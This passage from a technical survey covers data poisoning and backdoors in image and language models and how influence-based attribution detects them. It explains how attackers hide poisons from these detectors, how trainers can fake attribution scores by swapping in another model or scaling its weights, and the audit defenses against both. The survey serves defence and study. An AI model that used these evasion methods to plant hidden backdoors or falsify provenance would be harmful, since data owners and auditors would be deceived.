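| x = 3, y = 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x = 9, y = 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both points change the slope by 1, but the influence function estimates a change of 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The second point is more extreme, so it pulls the line closer to itself and leaves a smaller error. The influence estimate is multiplied by that error, so the point's strong pull on the line is part of why it looks harmless.

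If every example had the same leverage, all the estimates would be too small by the same factor and the ranking wouldn't change. But an ordinary example with almost no leverage and a real effect of 0.3 would get an estimate of about 0.3, so it would rank above the attacker's second point, whose real effect is more than three times as large.

### Correcting for leverage

*Rescaled Influence Functions*, by Ittai Rubinstein and Samuel Hopkins, proposes dividing each estimate by 1 − h. In logistic regression, the leverage also depends on the probability p that the model predicts:

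h = p(1 − p) · xᵀH⁻¹x

Software that has already inverted the Hessian H for an ordinary influence function can calculate this with almost no extra computation. The estimate for a group is the sum of the rescaled estimates for its members. Unlike in linear regression, the correction is approximate, because the Hessian depends on the parameters, which change when the model is retrained.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five classification tasks using photographs, emails and sound recordings. They removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the results with the estimates. The rescaled estimates were close to the retraining effects in nearly every case, while estimates from ordinary influence functions were usually too low. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates also ranked some groups incorrectly. The two methods agreed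 when there were many more examples than features, or when strong regularization limited the effect of any one example.

In their poisoning experiment, they gave a test photograph of a car or truck the wrong label and added it to the training set. They then estimated how much removing it would change the model's output for the same photograph. The rescaled estimates were again much closer to the results of retraining.

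Rubinstein and Hopkins say in their abstract that such attacks would fool detectors based on influence functions. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they compare the sizes of the estimates and don't report how often a detector would miss the poison. A poisoned example whose score is much too low might still have the highest score in the training set. They also didn't test an attack designed to evade the corrected method, and they don't expect that method to be a secure general defense against poisoning.

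These results are all for logistic regression on fixed features. A large neural network's Hessian is too big to invert exactly, so the correction would have to rely on approximations that these experiments didn't test. Confident predictions could also be a problem. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a poison that the model fits almost perfectly gets little correction for its leverage.

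### Many weak examples instead of one strong one

An attacker can also spread an effect over several examples. In the regression above, replacing the point at x = 9 with nine identical points at x = 3 and y = 10/3 still gives a fitted slope of 1. The next table shows how the slope changes as an investigator removes these points.

| Planted points removed | Slope after retraining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
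| 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0 |

Removing any one of the nine points changes the slope by only 0.012. The rescaled influence function gives exactly this number, so its scores for the individual points have no error. But the nine scores add up to only 0.11, while removing all nine points together changes the slope by 1. Even after removing eight of them, more than half of the attacker's effect remains.

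This happens because each planted point covers for the others. For k identical examples with a leverage of h each, the joint effect is

joint effect = k · (influence estimate of one) / (1 − k · h)

Each point has a leverage of 0.1, but the group has a leverage of 0.9. Dividing each estimate by 1 − 0.1 barely changes it, but getting the joint effect requires dividing by 1 − 0.9. The theorem behind the rescaled method assumes that training examples interact only weakly, which isn't true of near-copies. The method still worked well in experiments on groups of examples that Rubinstein and Hopkins chose for their similarity, so natural clusters may be less of a problem than deliberate copies.

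A more accurate score for single examples wouldn't solve this problem, because removing any one example and retraining has only a small effect. An investigator has to remove the suspected examples together. With thousands of examples, there are too many possible groups to try, so the investigator still needs a score to help choose which examples to group.

### Poisons that the model fits too well

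A group of poisoned examples can also lower its members' attribution scores by making them easy for a neural network to learn. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) demonstrated this with a deliberately easy test in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained small image networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". The resulting networks labeled every new zero "airplane", while networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten digits almost at random, so the 150 images clearly caused the behavior.

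Nevertheless, none of the four attribution methods tested consistently put the zeros among the five most influential examples for a new zero. Influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest. The networks had learned the zeros so well that their loss was often thousands of times smaller than the loss on the photographs. Since the loss gradient shrinks along with the loss, the zeros' scores were tiny.

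Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It is the reverse of the outlier bias that helped providers inflate their scores, since both come from the length of the training gradient. Their remedy, renormalization, divides the gradient by its length:

renormalized gradient = ∇L(z) / ‖∇L(z)‖

Only the direction of the gradient then matters. Their best method, GAS, compares the directions of the training and test gradients at several training checkpoints and adds up the results. Early checkpoints help because the network hasn't yet learned the poisons, so the gradients of the poisons still show how they change the network.

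Renormalization increased the area under the precision-recall curve for ranking the zeros by a factor of up to 25. This area is 1 when every poison ranks above every clean example. In a separate test without poisons, Hammoudeh and Lowd deleted the highest-ranked training examples for a test image and retrained. On average, deletions based on the renormalized rankings caused at least as many errors on that image as deletions based on the original ones, which suggests that the renormalized rankings are better at identifying influence in general.

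Ignoring the gradient's length discards useful information. An example with a tiny gradient may be irrelevant, but renormalization gives it the same weight as an example that changed the model a great deal. Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that large gradients have a large influence, but argue that existing methods rely on them too heavily.

They also built a complete cleanup procedure around GAS. It first looks for test inputs that have unusually many highly influential training examples, since these may be the attacker's targets. It then deletes the most influential examples for one such target, retrains the model, and repeats these steps until the model stops giving the attacker's answer. The table shows the results on four published attacks.

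| Attack | Poisons removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in image classification | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned text for sentiment analysis | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The cleanup procedure runs until the attack fails on the chosen target, so the attack always failed there. The two backdoors provide a better test because they also work on other inputs. After cleanup around one target, the speech backdoor's success rate across all its targets fell from 100% to 4.7%. The image backdoor's rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, so an investigator who checked only the first target would have declared the cleanup complete too early.

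### Tracing a bad output back to its causes

Later methods begin with an output that someone already knows is bad. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one misclassified image and computes an influence score for every training example. It then gives the image a random label, blurs or rotates it, and recomputes the scores. These changes break the connection between the image and the poisons, so the poisons' scores should fall, while the scores of clean examples follow no consistent pattern. The method flags an example if its score falls sharply under nearly all the changes.

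Δ-Influence was tested against three published attacks on two sets of small color photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacks were a visible patch, a faint pattern covering the whole image, and Witches' Brew, which alters images almost invisibly and keeps their correct labels. A cleanup counted as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after the flagged examples were deleted and the model was retrained. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six combinations of attack and dataset. EK-FAC, the influence function it builds on, succeeded in three on its own.

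Standard scores were particularly poor at finding the Witches' Brew poisons in CIFAR-10. Poisons made up 1% of the training images and 1.0% of the images TRAK flagged, so TRAK did no better than random selection. Of the images EK-FAC flagged, 0.8% were poisons. Δ-Influence did better, finding 19.4% of the poisons, or about 97 of the 500, but it flagged roughly 2,900 images in total.

Deleting this fifth of the poisons, along with about 2,800 clean images, stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the other 80.6% of the poisons, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisons were effective and that Δ-Influence had found them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second deletion removed no clean images. Deleting only the 97 detected poisons would have shown whether the clean images mattered.

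Undoing the faint-pattern attack, by contrast, required finding nearly all the poisons. For the visible patch, *Δ-Influence* cites earlier work in which deleting a random half of the poisons failed to remove the backdoor. Removing 19% of the poisons was enough for Witches' Brew, but removing 91% was too little for ToxicTextCLIP. The percentage of poisons found is therefore not very informative unless we also know how the attack distributes its effect among them.

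*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepT, an attribution method for language models that uses the model's internal representations instead of parameter gradients. RepT describes each example by two lists of numbers: the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and the direction in which training would push that state at the start of the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how similar their lists are to those of the bad output.

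They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which 250 were harmful or contained a backdoor. On the Llama 2 model, RepT's top 100 examples included an average of 99.6 planted ones in the search for harmful data and 99.9 in the search for the backdoor. Influence functions averaged 5.6 and 5.3, while a random choice would give 5. One reason for the gap is that short answers tend to have larger gradients, so many gradient methods rank them highly whatever their content. Influence functions did better with false facts, such as the claim that the symbol for silver is Na, but their top 100 included only 35 of the 100 planted examples, compared with 94 for RepT.

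These results show that RepT can recognize planted examples, which isn't quite the same as measuring their influence. The backdoor examples and test prompts all contained the same trigger, so, as expected, their internal representations were similar. To show that the highest-ranked examples caused the behavior, the researchers would need to delete them and retrain the model, which they didn't do in the main experiments. The planted data were fixed in advance, as were the attacks used to test Δ-Influence, so neither set of experiments shows how the method it tested would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

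### Attackers who know the method

Hammoudeh and Lowd ran two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker poisoned the images likely to have the lowest GAS scores. The area under the precision-recall curve fell by 7%, to 0.93, even though the attacker also knew the network's starting parameters.

The second was a stronger version of the attack that used correctly labeled images, which GAS had been worst at detecting. The attacker optimized the poisons both to change the prediction and to keep an estimate of their GAS scores low. GAS's result fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The procedure for finding the attacker's target also became slightly less accurate, with the true target's average rank worsening from 1.16 to 1.28.

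The attacker had to approximate the GAS score, because the exact score depends on the whole training process, which itself depends on the poisons. Limited computer memory also restricted the attack to 40 poisons instead of 50, and to fewer substitute models. An attacker with more computing power might have hidden the poisons better.

*TraceGuard* filters image-text pairs before training, without computing attribution scores. The filter is based on an argument about influence. A small set of poisons can change a large model only if many of them push it in the same direction, and this similarity should be visible in the data. The filter therefore looks for repeated phrases and for images whose captions don't fit those of similar images. It removes pairs that rank as suspicious on several such measures.

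Across 19 fixed attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. After filtering, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. But the filter also removed 5% to 10% of the data from single sources that contained no poisons, and 20% from a mixture of clean sources, evidently because repetition and odd captions are common in clean data too.

The team then let attackers who knew the filter adapt their images, their text or both. When the attackers varied only the wording, TraceGuard still found every poison in two attacks, BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav. In a third, the Text-Guided Backdoor, the share of poisons it found fell to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

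### Does hiding weaken the attack?

If poisons need a strong combined influence to work, as TraceGuard argues, an attacker who suppresses every sign of that influence should end up with a weaker attack. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, had described a similar trade-off for backdoors in image models, where adding more poisons made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Their defenses stopped every attack they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. However, they inspected and repaired the finished model and didn't try to trace the backdoor to particular training examples.

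The best evidence that evading detection weakens an attack comes from BadCLIP++. When attackers adapted both the images and the text, using four alternative wordings, TraceGuard found only 1% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate without any defense fell from 87.4% to 8.1%. In TraceGuard's tests, weakening five attacks without changing the number of poisons made the poisons harder to distinguish from clean data. This shows that stronger versions of the same attack design are easier to detect, but it doesn't rule out a different design that is both strong and hard to detect.

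The result for the Text-Guided Backdoor is less clear. After filtering, the adapted version had a success rate of 16.5%, well below the 31% that the original achieved with no filter, so varying the wording may have weakened the attack somewhat. The adapted version was still more useful to an attacker, because it was about ten times as successful as the original once the filter was in place.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's second attack is weak evidence for the trade-off. They report that the adapted attack lowered the GAS result by 7% but lost 19% of its success rate, which fell from 77.9% to an average of 63.1% over four pairs of classes. But they also attribute a fall from 77.9% to 64.3% to using fewer poisons and substitute models because of limited hardware. If 64.3% is the success rate of the smaller attack without hiding, then hiding lowered the rate by only about one percentage point. The hiding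 also achieved little, so the experiment doesn't show how much success an attacker would lose by hiding the poisons better.

The regression example shows that an attacker can hide planted data from a particular score without weakening the attack. In all three versions of the attack, the planted data raise the slope from 0 to 1, but the largest influence estimate for any planted point is 0.5 with the point at x = 3, 0.1 with the point at x = 9, and 0.011 with the nine identical points. However, the point at x = 9 has high leverage, which can itself be a warning sign, and the nine points require control over more of the training data.

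The poisons in any successful attack must have a combined influence, since removing all of them would by definition remove their effect. But each one may still have a low score, and a practical method may not recognize the group. Very few adaptive tests exist so far, and the researchers who developed the defenses ran the ones described here. Such tests can prove that a method has a weakness, but an evasion may fail only because the attacker didn't try hard enough.

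The trade-off is also weaker for attackers who can change more than the data. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that attackers able to edit the model's parameters could create backdoors that were both harder to detect and harder to remove than those made by poisoning alone.

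## Changing the scores by changing the trained model

A company that trains a model and computes its own attribution scores can change the scores without altering the training or test data. It can replace the honestly trained model with a slightly different one and calculate the scores correctly on that. Chhavi Yadav, Ruihan Wu and Kamalika Chaudhuri demonstrated this attack in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. A dishonest data provider, by contrast, has to alter examples and hope that they change the trainer's next model as planned.

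### Finding a model that gives the desired scores

Let θ* be the parameters that honest training produces, and t the training example that the trainer wants to promote. The trainer looks for other parameters θ′ that solve

minimize −I(t; θ′) + (1/|S|) · Σ I(z; θ′), subject to ‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≤ C

I(z; θ′) is the influence score of example z on the model θ′, added up over the test set. The sum in the objective runs over S, the set of training examples that currently rank above the target t. The trainer raises the target's score and lowers the scores of the examples in S. The constraint keeps θ′ within a distance C of the parameters from honest training, so that the two models have similar accuracy.

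The data and the declared training procedure are unchanged, so retraining by that procedure with and without t gives the same effect as before. The entire change in the score is therefore estimator error.

Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on linear classifiers that sort images using features from ResNet-50, a pre-trained image network. They picked 50 random training images from each of three datasets and tried to move each image to first place in a separate attack. Rewriting the objective let them attack even the largest classifier, which had about 206,000 parameters, using 7 GB of GPU memory.

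| Dataset | Training images | Honest accuracy | Success losing at most 3 points | Best success (accuracy lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% (5.7 points) |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% (5.4 points) |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% (3.8 points) |

A simpler baseline, which trains the model with extra weight on the target image, never moved an image to first place. Even when reaching the top 300 counted as success, it worked for at most 10% of targets within the 3-point limit. It did better only when the model lost much more accuracy. On the Pet images it succeeded every time, but accuracy fell by 87.3 points. The low-loss penalty is a likely reason for the baseline's poor results, since a model trained with extra weight on an image fits it almost perfectly.

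A 3-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 would raise the error rate from 10.2% to 13.2%, which isn't negligible. But an auditor who sees only the substituted model can't compare it with an honestly trained one, and 86.8% looks like a reasonable accuracy for a classifier of this kind.

The attack depends on knowing the test examples used for scoring. When Yadav and colleagues recomputed the scores with unfamiliar test images, the target often lost first place but still ranked fairly high, so the attack still worked when the list of winners was longer. An auditor who chooses the test examples after the trainer has fixed the model would make the attack harder, though not impossible.

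It is unclear whether the top-ranked examples in the experiments are the most harmful or the most helpful. They would be the most harmful under the standard formula, which the paper prints, but the pseudocode omits the minus sign, which reverses the ranking. The attack doesn't depend on which version the experiments used, because the same optimization can move an example up or down.

All of these classifiers are linear, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on a large neural network. Yadav and colleagues say the attack works because many models behave alike but depend on different training examples. Large networks have far more parameters to vary, so they would probably offer more such models, but the gradients of influence scores would also take much more computation.

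### Examples that no logistic model can promote

The attack cannot succeed for every example. Yadav and colleagues prove that for logistic regression and any k, there are a training set, a test set and a target example such that no choice of parameters puts the target among the top k.

The construction uses a test example and a target training example that have the same label and whose features lie along the same axis. The training set also contains k examples with that label but exactly opposite features, and all its other examples lie on other axes. In the influence formula for logistic regression, reversing an example's features while keeping its label reverses the sign of its score. Because nothing else shares the axis, changing the parameters can change the size of these scores but not their signs. The k opposite examples therefore always have positive scores, and the target always has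 a negative one. If high scores are supposed to mark helpful data, the two kinds of example swap places.

The theorem proves that such examples exist, but not that they are common in real data. It also doesn't explain why the attack failed on some images, since the search for θ′ can get stuck before finding a model that would have worked. The theorem covers only logistic regression on fixed features, so a trainer could still try different features or another type of model.

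### Scaling the weights

A trainer who wants to disturb the scores without choosing which example ranks highest can use a much simpler method. Logistic regression predicts one class if θᵀx is positive and the other if it is negative. Multiplying all the parameters by 5 leaves every sign unchanged, so the model's predictions and accuracy stay the same. But its probabilities move toward 0 and 1, and influence scores depend on those probabilities. The table shows the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, for three invented examples from the positive class.

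| Training example | 1 − p before | 1 − p after scaling by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| θᵀx = 2 (correct, more confident) | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| θᵀx = 1 (correct, less confident) | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| θᵀx = −1 (wrong) | 0.73 | 0.99 |

Before scaling, the factor for the misclassified example is 2.7 times that for the less confident correct one, and after scaling it is 148 times. Scaling also changes the Hessian, so the complete scores don't change in exactly these proportions, but misclassified examples tend to dominate.

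Yadav and colleagues used this trick against a procedure meant to make models fairer. The procedure computes influence scores on a base model, uses them to reweight the training examples, and trains a second model on the result. Yadav and colleagues scaled the base model on three standard datasets (income, rearrest and credit risk) and measured the difference between two groups in how often the second model gave a positive prediction. Scaling widened this gap on all three, with a maximum difference of 16%, while the second model's accuracy stayed about the same. The gap didn't grow steadily with the scaling factor, but an attacker can try many factors and keep the one that widens the gap most.

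The scaled model predicts the same classes as the original, but anyone who can see its probabilities would find it far too confident. Its average loss on test data would probably also rise. The trick would be easier to notice in a music generator whose royalties depend on the likelihood of each output, because scaling changes those likelihoods.

### A test for invented scores

A trainer could make up the scores instead of changing the model. Yadav and colleagues argue that an auditor can detect made-up scores without seeing the training data, provided the auditor knows the model's parameters and can submit test examples.

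In the influence formula, a score is the dot product of the test gradient and a vector that depends only on the model and the training example. An auditor who can't see this vector can work it out from the scores. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a training example scores 3 on a test example with gradient (1, 0) and −1 on one with gradient (0, 1). The hidden vector must be (3, −1), so a test example with gradient (2, 1) must score 2 · 3 − 1 = 5. If the trainer reports 9, the scores can't all have come from the formula. For a model with d parameters, the auditor needs d test examples with linearly independent gradients to find the hidden vectors, and more test examples to check them. That takes about 76,000 queries for the Pet classifier and is infeasible for a large language model.

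A substituted model passes this test because its scores follow from the formula. The test detects arbitrary invented scores, but it misses one of the most obvious ways to cheat, which is to double every score of a favored provider. The hidden vectors for that provider's data then double too, so the scores still pass every check.

An auditor who has some of the training examples can detect more tampering, because the formula is symmetric. The score of example a for a test on b equals the score of b for a test on a, and doubling only a's scores would break this equality. But scores computed honestly from a substitute model are also symmetric, so the auditor still needs evidence of where the model came from.

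The simplest check for someone with the full training data is whether the model minimizes the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. An honestly trained logistic model has an average gradient near zero, and scaling or shifting the model generally moves the gradient away from zero. Yadav and colleagues suggest this check as a defense. It works less well for neural networks, whose training usually stops short of a minimum, and a trainer could also pass it by choosing a favorable model from among many real minima.

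### Records of training

A stronger check would link the model to its data through the training process. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the trainer give a trusted verifier a transcript of the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier can rerun the training between two checkpoints and compare the result with the second one. Because this takes a lot of compute, the verifier reruns only a few segments and uses quicker tests on the rest.

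A language model briefly overfits to the text it has just seen, so one quick test checks whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it. If it doesn't, the trainer probably made the checkpoint up. The trainer must also derive the random seed from a cryptographic hash of the dataset, so that changing a single bit of the data completely changes the starting model and data order. Apart from rerunning segments, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run.

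Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristic and list attacks that the tests miss, including two that are relevant here. The tests can't detect small changes to the weights, such as those the substitution attack makes, and they may miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The trainer can also choose among seeds after seeing the scores, because the seed depends partly on a number that the trainer picks.

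A trainer can also forge training records. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced the idea that a single model can have valid-looking training logs from two different datasets. To remove a song from the record, the trainer replaces each batch that contains it with one that doesn't but changes the parameters in nearly the same way. The trainer then wouldn't have to lower the song's attribution score, because the song wouldn't be listed as training data.

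Such forgeries work only if the verifier tolerates small differences. Some tolerance is usually necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences for several types of network and found that the errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of hardware noise would therefore catch them. Perfect forgeries, which reproduce the gradient exactly, may still be possible. Infinitely many batches can produce the same gradient, but the forger needs one made of valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 255 and proper labels. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such a batch is computationally infeasible, but haven't proved it.

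*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. The system stores a signed fingerprint of the parameters before and after each update, along with a hash of the data used, and replays a random sample of updates. Liu and Sharma ran it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the larger runs, which were split across two processors, training took at most 19% longer. Replaying 1% of the updates almost always detected changes to the data on the scale of published poisoning attacks.

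Liu and Sharma also tested something close to model substitution. They trained a model honestly, then tried to change its outputs on selected text without changing the recorded fingerprint. The fingerprint check caught every attempt they report. They didn't try to change attribution scores while keeping the outputs fixed, as a dishonest scorer would want to do.

Random replay is better at catching many small violations than a single large one. With a 1% sample, an attack spread over 300 updates has a 95% chance of having at least one of them replayed, while a single dishonest update has a 1% chance. The substitution attack may need only one, a jump from θ* to θ′ near the end of training that the trainer records as an ordinary update. Replaying every update in the last part of training would make this much riskier for the trainer. The practical version of the system also depends on a small,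 obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption because the trainer is the potential adversary and controls the machine.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Trainers may refuse to show anyone their data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets them convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. To link the proof to particular data, the trainer first publishes a commitment, which hides the data but prevents anyone from changing it later.

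The central guarantee of a proof of training is soundness. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a popular method based on decision trees, defines this to mean that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the declared algorithm produces the committed model. A substituted model would fail because honest training wouldn't produce it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar guarantee for adapting a language model to new data, where the proof fails if the trainer swaps in an inadmissible example, skips an update or changes a hyperparameter.

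The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that would suit attribution well. The trainer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request any function of the dataset and weights, which could be an influence score, and receive a proof that the result is correct.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to the survey, training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model, and Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a network of only 10 million parameters. Work on larger models includes *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes proofs for language models. These proofs stop a trainer from using weights other than the committed ones or misreporting the value of the training objective. But commitment alone doesn't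 rule out manipulation, because a trainer could commit to θ′ from the start.

A dishonest trainer who sees the audit data in advance can also prepare a model for it and then truthfully prove that this model passes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several published schemes for certifying properties of hidden models. Most either didn't specify when the trainer learns which data the audit will use, or assumed that the training data or model could be trusted. The same risk applies to attribution because the substitution attack optimizes its scores for known test examples.

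A data market can avoid the substitution problem by using a score that doesn't involve a trained model. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of hospitals that sells patient data for $1 million, and a market operator that secretly moves 5% of the money from a small hospital to a large client. In the paper's system, the hospitals and the buyer commit to their data, and the operator proves that the payments follow from those data and an agreed formula. The formula groups similar examples into buckets and credits a training example if its label matches those of the buyer's examples in its bucket. The operator can create a proof in seconds to minutes, and anyone can check it in under 4.6 seconds.

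This protects the small hospital from the operator. But the formula measures how useful the data would be to a simple voting rule, and the buyer's model may have learned something quite different from the same data. The formula also applies only to classification, and a provider can still submit data designed to score well.

### Checking the scores by retraining

An auditor can also ignore the submitted model and check the scores against the results of retraining. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) shows that measuring the scores' prediction error is not enough, because the auditor doesn't know how low the error could be. Suppose the auditor trains models on random subsets of the data, and the scores predict their outputs with an average squared error of 0.22. The auditor can't tell whether that is good without knowing whether better scores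 would give 0.022. A trainer who pays for data in proportion to the scores could therefore halve them all, save half the money and blame the larger error on the difficulty of the task.

Their protocol compares the error with the lowest that any set of scores could achieve:

1. The auditor sends the trainer a list of random subsets and seeds.
2. The trainer trains a model on each subset and returns the models with its scores.
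3. The auditor secretly picks some of the subsets, repeats the training and rejects everything if a model doesn't match.
4. The auditor uses the returned models to estimate both the error of the scores and the lowest possible error, and accepts the scores if the two differ by at most ε.

Karchmer and colleagues prove that even a trainer with unlimited computing power can't get worse scores accepted, except with a small probability that the auditor chooses. The auditor's work grows with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

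The protocol is of limited use for payments because individual scores usually shrink as a dataset grows. When each example has an even chance of being in a subset, the difference in error equals the sum of the squared mistakes in the scores. Suppose 10,000 examples each have a true score of 0.0001. Halving them all adds 10,000 × 0.00005² = 0.000025 to the error, so an auditor who uses ε = 0.01 could accept the halved scores. Catching the fraud would require an ε below 0.000025, so 1/ε² would exceed 1.6 billion. The protocol is more practical when there are few scores and each is large, such as one for each of 20 record labels.

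### Choosing the method that suits the claim

All these checks rely on everyone having agreed on an attribution method beforehand. If the trainer can choose the method after seeing the results, it can pick one that gives the scores it wants without falsifying anything.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examined how much the choice of attribution method matters by comparing 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fell into four groups, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and overlapping words. Rankings from different groups had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible.

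They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same group. Among pairings from different groups, only those between word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65%. The pattern was similar across models and tasks, so a trainer could learn in advance which kind of method tends to favor its data.

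If four methods ranked documents independently, a document with no special influence would have a 34% chance of landing in the top 10% of at least one ranking. A company accused of using a pirated book could likewise look for the method that ranks the book lowest. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick a method to match a desired claim. They didn't compare the rankings with the results of retraining, so we can't tell from their study which method an honest company should have used.

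A zero-knowledge proof would correctly certify whichever method the company chose, so it wouldn't help here. The parties would have to fix the method, its settings, the random seeds and the rule for selecting test examples before anyone sees a score. If a license lets an AI company choose among several approved attribution providers, the company being audited still makes part of that decision.

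## Certificates, stability and payment rules as protection

Fixing the attribution method in advance limits the trainer's choices, but a data provider can still exploit the agreed method. One possible protection is a certificate, which is a proven bound on how far a score can move under a stated set of changes to the data. Other approaches don't act on the scores directly. The trainer can use a training procedure that limits the influence of any single example, or the market's designer can set payments so that participants lose money by lying.

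### A range of scores instead of one score

In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li and colleagues give each training example a range of scores, from the lowest to the highest it could get if the training data had been slightly different. If photograph A has a range of 4.5 to 5.5 and photograph B has a range of 2.5 to 3.5, A ranks above B under every change the certificate covers, so their order is certified. Overlapping ranges can't establish that the order is safe, but it still may be, because there may be no single change that both lowers A's score and raises B's.

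Li and colleagues measure how much two datasets differ by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that turns one into the other. For example, moving 10 of 1,000 examples by a distance of 5 each gives an average movement of 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.05. A certificate with radius r covers every dataset within distance r of the real one, whether the attacker moves many examples a little or a few examples a long way.

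For convex models such as regularized logistic regression, the range is

influence score ± r · L

where L measures how strongly the score can respond to movement in the data. New data change the Hessian. They also shift the trained parameters, which changes the gradients of both the training example and the test example. According to Li and colleagues, earlier formulas left out this second effect.

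This range is approximate because the formula drops terms of order r². The published algorithm estimates L by comparing pairs of existing training examples, but an attacker could add an example unlike any of them. Li and colleagues state that the range contains an example's retraining effect if r is at least 1/n times the largest distance between two examples and small enough that the dropped terms are negligible.

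These two conditions can conflict. In the earlier regression, with nine points at x = 1, y = 0 and an attacker's point at x = 9, y = 10, the influence function estimated that the attacker's point changes the slope by 0.1, but the actual change, measured by retraining, is 1. With the smallest radius the theorem allows, the algorithm gives a range of about −0.09 to 0.29, well below the actual change.

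### Changes in rare feature directions

Retraining a neural network on slightly different data can produce a very different model. Li and colleagues therefore use TRAK, which keeps the trained network fixed and compares gradient features. Their version leaves out the factor 1 − p, so the score is φ(z_test)ᵀ · Q⁻¹ · φ(z), where Q is the covariance matrix of the features with a small constant added to its diagonal. Each eigenvalue of Q is the variance of the training data in one direction, and multiplying by Q⁻¹ divides the feature component in that direction by this variance.

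Suppose the features have a common direction with variance 1 and a rare direction with variance 0.0001. A typical example then has a feature of about 1 in the common direction and 0.01 in the rare one. If the test example and the training example both have these features, the score is

1 × 1 / 1 + 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 2

The table shows what happens when one feature of the training example rises by 0.05.

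| Feature that rises | Euclidean distance moved | Change in score | Natural distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |

The same change has 100 times the effect in the rare direction. For a test example with equally large features in both directions, it would have 10,000 times the effect. A certificate based on ordinary Euclidean distance must allow for the worst direction, which makes the ranges extremely wide. Li and colleagues instead divide the movement in each direction by the standard deviation of the data there. They call the result the Natural distance, and the ranges based on it Natural W-TRAK. A change of 0.05 in the rare direction now counts as 5, in proportion to its effect on the score.

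They tested both distances on a ResNet-18 network and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They certified 68.7% of the ranking pairs under the Natural distance and none under the Euclidean distance, and L fell from 77 million to 1.01 million. However, they trained only the last layer of a network already trained on ImageNet, and that layer has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters. Training only the last layer is normally a convex problem, so the result doesn't show that the method works when all the layers are trained.

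The amplification also depends on the constant added to the diagonal of Q. Li and colleagues added 0.0001, which limits the amplification in any direction to 10,000, the figure they report. Adding 0.001 would have limited it to 1,000.

### What the certificate covers

The TRAK scores are the same under both distances, and only the permitted changes differ. A change of 0.05 in the rare feature just meets a limit of 0.05 on Euclidean distance, but its Natural distance is 100 times that limit. Natural W-TRAK therefore succeeds partly because it excludes the changes that move scores most.

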